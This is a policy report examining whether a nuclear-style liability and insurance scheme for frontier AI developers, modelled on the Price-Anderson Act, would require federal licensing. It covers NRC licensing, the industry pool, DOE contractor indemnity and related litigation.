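# Would a nuclear-style liability scheme for frontier AI need federal licensing?

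## What is nuclear-style liability channeling, and why apply it to frontier AI?

Liability channeling is a legal arrangement that directs the cost of an accident to one party, whoever caused it. Governments built it into nuclear law in the 1950s and 1960s, when private companies were starting to run reactors and a bad accident could have cost more than any of them owned. Under the American version, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the company that runs a reactor carries insurance for everyone who might owe damages. A shared pool funded by the owners of all large reactors covers damages beyond that insurance, and the law limits the total. Some researchers now want a similar scheme for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them.

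### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm for damages, or money to compensate them. In most cases the claimant has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, the claimant only has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. If a company has liability insurance, it pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays damages up to the policy's limit.

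Liability does not fully deter defendants who are judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Shavell also gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets, which may decide to build a nuclear reactor that could cause billions in losses because most of those losses would fall on other people.

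Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the loss and *y* the firm's assets. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm under strict liability never pays more than *y*, so it minimizes *x + p(x)y*, and if *y* is well below *L* it will spend too little on care. For example, a safety measure that costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 saves $5 million in expected losses, so it is worth buying. But it saves a firm with $1 billion in assets only $500,000 in expected payments, so the firm does better to skip it.

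Insurance could close this gap, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 took out full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise have borne. This is the case for making insurance compulsory. Even then, Shavell found, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check for a safety device, it will price the policy accordingly, and the firm will install the device. But if it can't tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, it will charge the same premium either way, and the utility will have less reason to train them well than if it had no insurance. Much of what an AI company does for safety, such as testing a model properly or delaying a release, seems similarly hard for an insurer to assess.

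### One accident, two kinds of channeling

Suppose a valve fails at a reactor, radiation escapes, and the neighbors suffer $900 million in losses. A court finds that the valve's manufacturer, which has $50 million in assets, built it badly. Under ordinary tort law, the neighbors could collect at most $50 million from the manufacturer, plus any insurance it had. For the rest, they would need a separate case against the reactor's operator.

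American nuclear law uses economic channeling, which means that others can still be sued, but the operator's insurance and indemnity cover their liability. If a plant's neighbors sued a valve manufacturer and won, the manufacturer would pay nothing from its own funds. The operator's policy provides omnibus coverage, which protects anyone who may be liable for the accident, including suppliers and parties outside the contract. At present levels, if claims totaled $900 million, the operator's insurer would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the country's large reactors would share the remaining $400 million, at about $4.2 million per reactor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* describes the same arrangement, in which a supplier is liable in principle but the operator bears the economic burden.

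Under legal channeling, which the international nuclear conventions use, only the operator can be held liable, so the neighbors would have no claim against the valve manufacturer. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, provides that "no other person shall be liable for damage caused by a nuclear incident". The neighbors would sue the operator, whose insurance would pay up to the national limit. The operator generally could not recover the money from the manufacturer. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) describes both systems and compares their economics.

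If the funds behind the two systems were the same size, the neighbors would receive the same amount. The systems differ in whom the neighbors can sue, but in practice even that may matter less than it seems. Faure and Vanden Borre recount that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a single law firm represented the plant's operator, designer and builder, because the same source of money covered all three.

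Neither system makes a careless supplier, such as a valve manufacturer, pay the victims. The usual economic objection to channeling is that this weakens suppliers' financial incentive to prevent accidents. In an AI scheme, the same concern would apply to chip makers, cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model.

### What Congress wanted, and what the scheme holds now

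In 1957, Congress wanted to make sure money was available for victims and to remove the threat of liability that was keeping private firms out of nuclear power. Both aims appear in a finding that is now in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, in the words "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry".

The evidence for the second aim came largely from the industry. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, spokesmen for utilities and reactor component makers refused to take part without a limit on their liability. Because the companies wanted the limit, they had a strong incentive to sound unwilling to compromise. But a federal trial court that was hostile to the Act later also found it substantially likely that Duke Power could not have finished and run two of its plants without the protection.

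That case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), which upheld the limit. The trial court had struck it down partly because a company that knows its liability is limited may grow careless. The Supreme Court answered that the limit did not weaken the detailed government review of every application to build or run a reactor, and that a utility that suffered an accident would itself face huge losses and possibly bankruptcy. Shavell's model, published eight years later, somewhat weakens the bankruptcy point, because the fear of bankruptcy stops growing once damages exceed what the firm owns. Much of the Court's answer then depends on the licensing review. Anyone who copies the liability limit for AI without licensing would need another answer to the trial court's objection.

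Under the Act in 1957, the operator bought $60 million of private insurance and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the public money with retrospective premiums, which each member of an industry pool owes only after an accident.

| Source of money | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million per site |
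| Industry pool | none | $315 million (63 reactors × $5 million) | $15.0 billion (95 reactors × $158.0 million) |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | $105 million | none for large reactors |
| Total for one accident | $560 million | $560 million | $15.5 billion |

The current sums come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damages threaten to exceed both layers, a 5% surcharge raises each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that total, Congress has committed to review the accident and do what is necessary for full compensation, but it has not named a source for the money. Federal indemnity is the government's promise to pay a company's liability within stated limits. Under the U.S. Code, the only licensees that still receive it are those required to have less than $560 million of their own financial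 protection, a threshold large reactors passed long ago. Department of Energy contractors whose work carries a nuclear risk also still receive it, under a separate and much higher limit.

These remain the latest official figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the same amounts per site and per reactor. Its count of 95 reactors includes the 94 in operation and one unit at San Onofre in California that still belongs to the pool. There were still 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). In 2024, Congress added 40 years to the authority to cover new reactors, which now runs to December 31, 2065. Reactors already in the scheme stay covered for as long as they operate.

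The operator of a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for the first layer, which provides $500 million of insurance. Operators pay nothing into the pool until there is an accident, and then they owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The pool therefore yields at most about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay out in full.

Nobody knows how the pool would perform, because no American accident has ever reached it. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. They paid quickly, advancing living expenses to evacuated families. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have passed $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for a similar accident, with three reactors failing at one site, at $47.8 billion. Critics call the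 gap between the limit and the possible damage a subsidy to the industry. Supporters answer that victims get a certain and fairly prompt source of payment, which an ordinary lawsuit might never give them.

### Why people compare the two industries

In this report, a frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the largest scale. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

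Few companies train models of that size, the losses people fear from them are rare and very large, and insurers have almost no loss history from which to calculate premiums. Nuclear power was in much the same position in 1957. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues from this similarity for applying the nuclear model to AI. Frontier developers are partly judgment-proof, so liability alone will not make them careful enough. Trout adds that the developers who pull ahead are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the danger, and a compulsory premium would charge them for that risk before anything goes wrong. In practice, a company cannot pay victims more than it has, so a legal limit on liability set well above that amount and backed by insurance would leave victims better off than they are now.

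That last argument is good as long as the limit is high and someone will sell the insurance. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers closely, as nuclear insurers do when they send engineers to inspect plants. It is far from clear whether an outsider can judge the safety of an AI model as well as an engineer can judge a cooling system, and by Shavell's reasoning the effect of insurance on care depends on this. Trout also wants only the developer to be liable, which is closer to the legal channeling of the conventions than to American practice.

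When a pool has few companies, its members are easy to identify, but there are fewer of them to share a loss. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. To match the $15 billion behind American reactors, each would have to owe $3 billion.

Frontier AI differs most from nuclear power in its physical form. A reactor stands on one site, and the insurance, pool payments and inspections are all tied to that site or its reactor. An AI model is software, so its developer can run it in many data centers at once, other companies can run copies if the developer publishes it, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. As a result, a model may have no single operator in the nuclear sense.

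Harm from AI will also often depend on what a user does with the model. Everyone in the valve example was trying to generate electricity safely, but an AI customer may set out to use the model for a cyberattack, or a hospital may rely on it for something the developer warned against. Price-Anderson insurance can cover accidents that result from theft or sabotage, but sabotage of a reactor is exceptional, whereas millions of strangers use an AI model every day. If the drafters of an AI scheme copied omnibus coverage word for word, it could pay the damages that an attacker owes, so they would have to decide whether they want that.

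Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies the scheme covers. Operators of large reactors are covered automatically, because running one without a federal license is illegal and the license requires proof of financial protection, usually insurance. The legal event that brings a company into a liability scheme is its attachment, and frontier AI developers have no settled equivalent. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations brings a developer under California's transparency rules, but it does not require the developer to insure itself or join a pool. Congress could create an attachment for AI through a license, a government contract, or a registry, which is an official list that companies must join by submitting information, without needing approval to operate.

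## How does a reactor license bring Price-Anderson coverage into force?

Congress made financial protection a condition of the reactor licenses that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues. For a large reactor, the same condition makes its operator a member of the industry pool. The operator doesn't apply separately to the liability scheme, and it can't keep its license if it declines the coverage.

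### Which licenses carry the condition

Under section 2210(a) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, some licenses "shall" include a requirement that the holder "have and maintain financial protection", while others "may" include it if the Commission so decides. In 1990 Congress removed new uranium enrichment plants from the scheme.

The "shall" group consists of reactor licenses and construction permits. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Commission, explains that the group ranges from the largest power reactors to the smallest research and testing reactors. The Commission doesn't choose whether the scheme applies to a reactor, but it has some say over the amount of cover required. For a small reactor, it can set a lower sum after weighing the price of insurance and the reactor's size, location and purpose. Congress removed that discretion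 for reactors of 100 megawatts or more, whose operators must have as much cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms.

The Commission may also require financial protection for licenses to hold nuclear materials, such as plutonium, uranium and the radioactive isotopes used in medicine, but it has mostly chosen not to. It has used this power mainly for plants that turn plutonium into reactor fuel. From August 1, 1977, it required any such plant authorized to hold 5 kilograms or more of plutonium to have $125 million of financial protection, which it later raised to $200 million. It also extended coverage to spent fuel that two utilities, Carolina Power & Light and Duke Power, produced at one of their reactors and stored at another.

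The Commission then considered everyone else who held nuclear materials. Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied what an accidental release from a fuel fabrication or radioisotope plant would cost, and the Commission's staff refined that work and did their own study. The Commission concluded that it had no apparent need to extend the scheme to them. In 1988 Congress told it to look again at companies that make radioactive drugs. After negotiated rulemaking, the arbitrator decided against covering them. These companies still need licenses, but their licenses don't bring them into Price-Anderson.

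Like the computing thresholds in AI laws, the 5-kilogram threshold for plutonium is fairly easy for a regulator to measure and only a rough guide to how much harm an accident would do. But the Commission already licensed everyone on both sides of its threshold, so it knew who the smaller companies were.

Enrichment plants increase the share of uranium-235 in uranium so that it can be used as reactor fuel. Under section 2243 of the U.S. Code, Price-Anderson does not apply to any enrichment plant built after November 15, 1990. The operator still needs a license, and the Commission must require liability insurance as a condition of that license, in whatever amount the Commission judges appropriate. The operator gets no limit on its liability, no federal indemnity and no backing from a pool.

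| License | Required insurance or other protection | Industry pool | Federal indemnity | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power reactor | $500 million | Yes | None | Yes |
| Plutonium fuel plant | $200 million | No | $360 million | $560 million |
| Most other materials licenses | None under Price-Anderson | No | None | None |
| Enrichment plant built after November 15, 1990 | Set by the Commission | No | None | None |

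Section 2210(c) sets the government's indemnity for a plutonium plant at $500 million, minus the amount by which the plant's required protection exceeds $60 million. A plant required to have $200 million of protection exceeds that threshold by $140 million, so its indemnity is $360 million. The plant pays the Commission $5,000 a year for the indemnity.

The table matters for AI because it separates licensing, required insurance and liability protection, which people tend to discuss as a package. Most companies that handle nuclear materials have a license with no liability scheme attached. A license can also require a company to buy insurance without giving it any protection in return. If frontier developers were licensed, Congress would still need to decide separately whether to limit their liability and whether to make them share one another's losses.

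### One plant, from application to coverage

Suppose a utility plans to build a single 1,000-megawatt reactor. The procedure is in Part 140 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published online as the eCFR. Under the eCFR's *General Provisions*, Part 140 applies to both applicants for a reactor license and holders, so the utility is subject to the rules before it has permission to run the reactor. In March 2026 the Commission extended these rules to applicants under Part 53, its newer licensing route.

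Nuclear fuel usually reaches the site before the reactor can start. The utility needs a separate license to store it there, and the Commission requires proof of $1 million in financial protection before granting one. The sum is small because fresh fuel in storage is far less dangerous than a running reactor. The utility also signs an indemnity agreement with the Commission at this point. Under the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, the agreement takes effect with the fuel license or with permission to operate, whichever comes earlier. Coverage therefore starts around the time something on the site could first cause a nuclear accident, which may be years after construction begins.

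Before the reactor runs, the utility must raise its protection to $500 million. It may rely on its own resources if it files three years of financial statements with an accountant's opinion and shows that it clearly has the money. Arceneaux and colleagues found that operators have always bought insurance instead. When they reported, one association, American Nuclear Insurers, was writing all the country's nuclear liability policies.

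The utility files a copy of the policy, with a certificate from the insurers that the copy is true and the policy is in force. The Commission can ask for evidence that the insurers have legal authority to do business in the United States and are clearly able to pay. If the Commission is satisfied, it records its approval in the license. After that, the utility can't replace the insurance with another kind of protection without written consent. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the utility must tell the Commission about the renewal or file other proof of financial protection.

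The name "indemnity agreement" is slightly misleading for a reactor of this size, because the government no longer indemnifies large reactors. The agreement now mainly guarantees the pool. If the utility doesn't pay a retrospective premium it owes, the Commission can pay it and then collect the money from the utility. The yearly fee for the agreement can be as low as $100, or $1,000 if the utility offers its own accounts as evidence that it could pay its premiums.

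The utility joins the pool on the day it receives its license. It doesn't pay anything then, but on that day and on every anniversary of the indemnity agreement it has to show that it could pay its share. The Commission accepts a surety bond, a letter of credit, a standing loan arrangement, government securities held in escrow, or another guarantee it approves. It also accepts a certified financial statement if it shows that the utility could raise the cash within three months.

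This yearly check directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, at least for the pool payment, because a company that looked able to pay when it joined may not be able to ten years later. This risk would be greater for an AI pool than for a nuclear one. Many utilities have steady revenue from customers who need electricity, whereas a frontier developer could lose much of its market value within a few months.

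### What happens to a company that won't pay

Suppose an accident at another company's reactor uses up the first $500 million, and the insurers ask our utility for its share. If the utility refuses, the Commission requires it to submit financial statements immediately. The Commission can then pay the premium itself, which gives the United States a lien, or legal claim, on all the utility's property until the government recovers the money.

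If the Commission decides that the utility could afford to repay, the utility has 120 days to do so. If it doesn't, the Commission takes steps to suspend its license for 30 days, and can terminate the license if the debt is still unpaid after that. Congress also allowed the Commission to write stronger terms into its agreements, including a company's advance consent to the automatic revocation of its license.

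If a company is licensed to run more than one reactor, the Commission can charge it less than the standard amount in a year when the full charge would cause undue hardship to the company or its customers, and collect the difference later with interest. This makes sense because a utility pays its premiums from electricity sales, so shutting down the reactor of a company already short of cash would make it less likely to pay. Our utility has only one reactor, so it wouldn't qualify for this relief. However, it would face suspension over an unpaid premium only if the Commission found it able to repay.

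The threat of suspension is therefore aimed at companies that can pay but would rather not. Nobody knows how well it would work, because the Commission has never had to collect a premium this way. Carrying it out could also deprive customers of a large source of power over a debt unrelated to the plant's safety.

The Commission can also suspend or revoke an operator's license, or issue whatever order it thinks necessary, if the operator lets its insurance fall below the required level. It doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove in court that anyone has been harmed. This is probably more important for victims than the procedure for unpaid premiums, because it keeps the first $500 million of insurance in place.

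### Reducing coverage when the plant closes

Once the utility shuts the reactor down and removes its fuel, the chance of a serious accident falls, and the utility will want to stop paying for cover it no longer needs. Neither the Act nor Part 140 has a lower tier for large reactors that have closed, so the Commission deals with them one at a time, using a general power to grant exemptions that the law allows and that are in the public interest. Arceneaux and colleagues describe operators reducing their coverage in this way as decommissioning proceeds.

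NRC staff have been trying to replace these exemptions with a rule since the 2010s. Under the version they gave the Commission in 2018, an operator that met certain criteria could cut its insurance to $100 million and leave the pool. The NRC argued in the Federal Register (2022) that requirements should fall as the risk falls, with less need for individual permissions. A final version went to the commissioners for review on January 31, 2024, according to the NRC's history of the rulemaking.

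In August 2026, Part 140 still had no lower tier for closed reactors. That September, the Commission proposed a much broader overhaul of its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten planned changes, including clearer decommissioning requirements, but liability insurance is not among them.

The other members of the pool have a stake in this, because each reactor that leaves takes $158 million with it. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. At today's rate, the pool would shrink by about $2.5 billion if all 16 left. This isn't a reason to keep closed reactors in the pool, since their owners would then be paying for risks they no longer create. But a pool's size does depend on how well its industry is doing, so its designers need a rule for exit as well as entry.

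Deciding when a developer could leave the pool would be harder under an AI scheme. A reactor without fuel can't have a reactor accident, but a developer that stops training frontier models may still have old ones running on customers' computers, and it can't recall copies of any it has published. A rule that released developers as soon as they stopped training would let them leave while people were still using the models for which they had to join.

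### How suppliers without a license get coverage

The manufacturer of the faulty valve in the earlier example has no reactor license, has filed no proof of insurance, and owes the pool nothing. The omnibus coverage in the operator's policy still protects the manufacturer.

Arceneaux and colleagues give Three Mile Island as an example. The coverage there protected each company that owned and operated the plant, supplied design, engineering or maintenance services, or sold equipment for it. The neighbors could bring their claims to the operator and didn't need to sue all of these companies or work out which was at fault before they could reach the money.

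One license can therefore cover hundreds of companies, and the Commission doesn't need a list of them. It checks the operator's insurance, and the terms of the coverage extend protection to the other companies. A company that sold a pump 20 years ago has the same protection as the firm that designed the reactor.

The protection is tied to the plant, however. Price-Anderson doesn't cover the manufacturer if it sells an identical valve to a chemical works, or to an enrichment plant built after 1990, even though the same Commission licenses the enrichment plant. A supplier's protection depends on whether its customer's license brings Price-Anderson into force.

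The limit on liability also protects suppliers. Congress capped the combined liability of everyone the scheme covers, so after an accident at a large reactor, a court can't make suppliers pay damages above the cap. Suppliers get this protection without accepting any of the conditions that the operator accepts. If an AI scheme copied this arrangement, a cloud provider could rent computing power to a covered developer and have its liability capped without showing a regulator how it checks its customers.

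The operator's insurance and indemnity contracts can also change what victims have to prove. In 1966, many states did not have strict liability for nuclear accidents, so a victim might have had to prove negligence. Congress dealt with this through a waiver in both the standard insurance policy and the standard indemnity agreement. The waiver takes effect if the Commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then need to prove only their injury or damage, its monetary amount, and that the release of radioactive material caused it.

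The waiver is a useful precedent for AI, where it may be very hard to prove that a developer was careless. Congress could make strict liability a term of the coverage without changing the states' general negligence law. But Congress would need leverage to get developers to sign, which the license provides in nuclear law.

### How the number of licenses sets the size of the pool

In 1975 Congress set each large reactor's maximum share of the pool at $5 million for one accident. The total for an accident stayed at $560 million, so every new reactor reduced what the government might have to pay. If *n* is the number of large reactors and *I* is the private insurance at each plant, both sums in millions of dollars, the federal share was

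*560 − I − 5n*

The federal share was still $105 million in 1978. Insurers raised their part to $160 million the following year. In November 1982 the Commission licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the pool to $400 million at $5 million per reactor. With the $160 million of insurance, that made exactly $560 million, so the federal share fell to zero.

This didn't require another vote in Congress, which had written the formula in 1975. The Commission changed the amounts each time it issued a license, though its reasons for issuing licenses had nothing to do with insurance. From then on, each new license added $5 million to the money available to victims, because Congress had provided that the limit would rise along with the pool.

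The pool would have grown slowly if Congress had left each member's share at $5 million. In 1988 Congress raised the share to $63 million, which brought the total for one accident to $7.34 billion. The $63 million share was a compromise, and Congress noted that it was about half of what a utility would pay in waste disposal fees over a reactor's 40-year life. Raising what each member owed enlarged the pool much more than adding members did, and the same would be true of an AI pool with only a handful of developers.

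How much a plant owes under Price-Anderson depends partly on what the law counts as one reactor. The first layer of insurance is required per site, so a plant with three large reactors needs a single $500 million policy. Payments to the pool are charged per reactor, so the same plant owes up to $474 million for an accident elsewhere. In 2005 Congress made an exception for smaller reactors on the same site, which count as one if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300. Four 300-megawatt reactors on one site therefore owe up to $158 million in total, while two 600-megawatt reactors owe up to $316 million, although both plants can produce the same amount of electricity.

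Counting reactors is simple and leaves little to argue about after an accident, but it doesn't account for risk. Operators owe the same amount for a 600-megawatt reactor as for a 1,300-megawatt one, however well each is run. An AI pool could count developers, models or computing power. If it counted developers, a company with one frontier model would owe as much as a company with ten. If it counted models, developers would have a reason to describe several models as versions of one. Computing power might track risk more closely, but someone would have to measure it, and the total would change with every training run.

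### What the license does for the scheme

A reactor license serves six functions under Price-Anderson. An AI scheme would need a way to perform each of them, but it wouldn't have to be a license. The Department of Energy performs several of them by contract.

- It names the payer. The Commission issues the license to an identified company, which must then arrange the insurance and owe the pool payments, even if a supplier caused the accident.

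- It bounds the activity. Where the government still indemnifies a licensee, its promise covers liability "arising out of or in connection with the licensed activity". On a broad reading, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, Price-Anderson coverage can include moving fuel to the plant, storing waste there and carrying radioactive material away. It wouldn't include the same company's gas plants.

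- It dates the coverage. Nobody has to argue after an accident about whether the operator had joined the scheme yet, because the agreement takes effect on a date that the license fixes.

- It carries conditions. Besides insurance, the Commission can require an applicant to give up any immunity from liability that it has under state or federal law. An operator that has signed an indemnity agreement must also sign later amendments when the Commission's rules or orders call for them.

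- It allows enforcement. The Commission can stop a company from operating if its insurance lapses or it won't repay a premium. A fine or a lawsuit could also put pressure on the company, but a fine means little to a company that is already unable to pay its debts.

- It supplies the base for assessments. The Commission knows how many large reactors there are because it licensed all of them, so it can work out each one's share before an accident happens.

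## How does a Department of Energy contract give coverage without a license?

The Department of Energy hires companies and universities to run its weapons plants and laboratories and to clean up old nuclear sites. Most of this work doesn't involve a plant that the NRC licenses and covers. The contractors instead get Price-Anderson protection through their contracts with the department, under section 170d of the Atomic Energy Act.

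### The government pays from the first dollar

Suppose a company manages tanks of radioactive waste for the department, a tank leaks, and the neighbors win $900 million in damages. At a power reactor, the operator's insurer and the industry pool would share the bill. Under a department contract, the government would pay all of it. The government covers up to $16.6 billion per accident, which is also the limit on everyone's combined liability. That figure dates from a 2023 inflation adjustment. The department could require contractors to buy insurance for the first part of any loss, but it provides the protection itself, so contractors pay no premiums for this coverage and belong to no pool.

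The coverage is omnibus, as it is for reactors, meaning that it extends to anyone who may be liable. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) repeats a 1957 Senate example in which a badly maintained airplane crashes into a reactor and the indemnity covers the airline. If an AI model helped to cause a radiation leak at one of the department's sites, the indemnity would presumably cover its developer too. The Act would not protect the developer from liability for any other kind of harm.

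A contractor keeps its coverage even if it commits gross negligence or willful misconduct. This is generous to contractors, but otherwise the victims of the most careless companies could collect only from those companies' own assets. Congress also exempted these agreements from the usual rule that a federal agency can't commit money before Congress has appropriated it, so the department's promise is binding from the start.

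The government has paid little under the indemnity so far. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, puts all payments before the 1988 renewal at about $1.5 million, compared with $124 billion of spending under the contracts. A later settlement over Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, cost about $78 million. Brown wrote for a group of energy contractors, who benefit from the indemnity. A few decades without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of what the government might have to pay.

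A contractor with this much protection has little to fear from a lawsuit. In 1988 Congress considered excluding gross negligence from the coverage or letting the government recover its money from contractors at fault, but chose civil penalties instead. The department can impose them on contractors, subcontractors and suppliers that break its nuclear safety rules. A nonprofit contractor's penalties can't exceed the fees it received in the contract year of the violation.

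Penalties avoid one weakness of damages in Shavell's model. The department can fine a contractor before anyone gets hurt, and the fine can be small enough for the contractor to pay. But someone has to write the safety rules and find violations. The department does this for its contractors, as the NRC does for its licensees, so coverage by contract still requires a regulator even though it doesn't require a license.

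### Why coverage became automatic in 1988

Federal indemnity for nuclear contractors is older than Price-Anderson. The Manhattan Engineering District, the War Department office that built the first atomic bombs, negotiated indemnity agreements with its contractors in the early 1940s. Each tier of contractors had to arrange its own indemnity, and the terms varied. According to Brown, a member of the public harmed by a subcontractor might therefore have had less protection than someone harmed by the main contractor.

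Omnibus coverage dealt with most of that problem in 1957, but the government could still choose whether to put indemnity in a particular contract. Congress removed that choice in 1988 by providing that the Secretary of Energy "shall" enter into an indemnity agreement with anyone whose contract work carries a risk of nuclear liability. It also raised the limit from $500 million to more than $7 billion.

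Contractors had told Congress that they would refuse the department's work without this protection. According to Brown, the department would then have had to use federal employees or hire less competent, judgment-proof companies. The contractors' warning was self-serving, but it is plausible that judgment-proof companies would have taken the work, because they have less to lose in an uninsured accident and so less reason to turn down a dangerous contract.

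The Department of Energy puts a standard indemnity clause in every contract that carries a nuclear risk. If a contracting officer forgot the clause in the contract for the waste tanks, the department believes the coverage would still hold, because including the clause is "not a condition precedent" to it. The department's view on this deserves more weight than a contractor's would, because the department would have to pay.

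Coverage still requires a contract, but the department defines the word broadly. It can be a lease, a fixed-price order, an agreement among several parties, or any other contractual arrangement that directly benefits the department. If the contractor also needs an NRC license for the work and that license brings Price-Anderson coverage, the NRC's system applies instead of the department's indemnity.

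### When a later owner causes the harm

The accident must also be sufficiently related to the contract work. The department's report gives the example of a company that buys radioactive material from the government. The sale is a contract, but if the buyer then mishandles the material in its own business, the indemnity doesn't apply. It would apply if the sales contract required the buyer to do work for the department with the material and that work caused the accident. It would also apply if one of the department's contractors had caused the accident by packing the material badly before the sale.

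A dispute over wartime uranium in St. Louis has put this example in doubt. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works refined uranium there for the atomic weapons program from 1942. In 1962 it signed an indemnity agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission's indemnity duties later passed to the NRC and the Department of Energy. In 1966 the Commission sold about 117,000 tons of leftover material to a private company, whose lender soon foreclosed. Cotter Corporation bought much of it from the lender, starting in June 1967. Cotter had a federal license to handle the material, but neither that license nor any contract of its own included indemnity.

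In 2012 more than 500 people sued Mallinckrodt, Cotter and others, blaming radioactive waste for illnesses and deaths. Cotter settled, and in 2022 it asked the government for about $15 million to cover the settlement and its legal costs, relying on the agreement Mallinckrodt had signed 60 years earlier.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case in 2023. It agreed with the government that neither a contract nor a license entitled Cotter to indemnity. Cotter had handled the material after Mallinckrodt was finished with it and had contributed nothing to Mallinckrodt's work for the government.

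The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States* (2025). The law covers liability "arising out of or in connection with the contractual activity", and the judges read those words broadly. Mallinckrodt's work had created the material, which stays dangerous long after a contract ends and could foreseeably pass through several hands. Cotter also made its first purchase three weeks before Mallinckrodt's contract expired. The judges noted that in 1962 Congress had required a closer tie to contract work for accidents abroad but had left the wording for domestic accidents unchanged.

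The government asked the Supreme Court to review the Federal Circuit's ruling. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) argues that indemnity covers only work done for the benefit of the United States, and that Cotter bought the material for its own profit. Under the Federal Circuit's reading, taxpayers could owe up to $16.6 billion for an accident caused by a company that never dealt with the government. The brief adds that more than 18,000 people and organizations hold licenses to handle nuclear material, most of them without indemnity. The exposure is probably smaller than that number suggests, because the ruling helps only those who can trace their material to somebody else's indemnified work.

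Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 26, 2026. Cotter hasn't won its money yet, because the Federal Circuit decided only that the facts Cotter alleged were enough for the case to go forward. The judges applied the law as it stood in the 1960s, but the words they interpreted are still in section 170d. In March 2026 Cotter filed a second suit, for about $9 million, over what it calls a "virtually identical" claim.

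Cotter has also been fighting over which court should hear its neighbors' claims. A federal trial judge in Missouri sent one group's lawsuit back to state court, reasoning that Price-Anderson didn't apply to a company without a relevant license or indemnity agreement. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed in January 2022. It held that federal courts have jurisdiction over every nuclear incident, whether or not the defendant has a license or indemnity agreement, according to Justia's *In Re: Cotter Corporation* (2022). In another St. Louis case, the Eighth Circuit let residents pursue state-law tort claims under the Act, and the Supreme Court let that ruling stand on May 18, 2026 (Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026)).

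The Act therefore applies in part to a company with neither a license nor an indemnity agreement. The company's victims can have their claims heard in federal court under Price-Anderson rules. The company may be able to draw on an indemnity the government promised to someone else, as any supplier can and as Cotter is trying to do. It doesn't have to buy insurance or pay into the pool. It thus gets much of the scheme's benefit with almost none of the burden, which is tolerable in nuclear law because a licensee or the government has usually taken on that burden already.

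### Test reactors without an NRC license

Since 2025 the department has been authorizing some privately funded test reactors itself, so their developers don't need an NRC license first. The developers sign an Other Transaction Agreement, a flexible contract outside the government's normal purchasing rules. World Nuclear News' *Terrestrial Energy, Oklo execute DOE agreements* reports that Terrestrial Energy signed one for a pilot reactor and that Oklo has an agreement for a plant to make radioisotopes. The test reactor program's successor is called Launch Pad, and the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Launch Pad FAQ* (2026) says that moving to the new program won't set developers back.

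The department's indemnity should cover these reactors, judging by the law and the program's design, although the agreements themselves may add conditions. An Other Transaction Agreement is a contract, a test reactor carries a nuclear risk, and no NRC coverage displaces the department's. It is less clear that the work benefits the government, because the developer pays for the reactor and hopes to sell more of them. The program's wording seems designed to address this. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Test reactor fuel fabrication will be fast-tracked by DOE under new pilot program*, developers act "under contract with and for the account of" the department, and the reactors serve research, development and demonstration.

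The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects each agreement to settle what compensation, if any, a developer receives. But a developer shouldn't need to bargain for indemnity, because since 1988 the department has had to provide it whenever section 170d applies.

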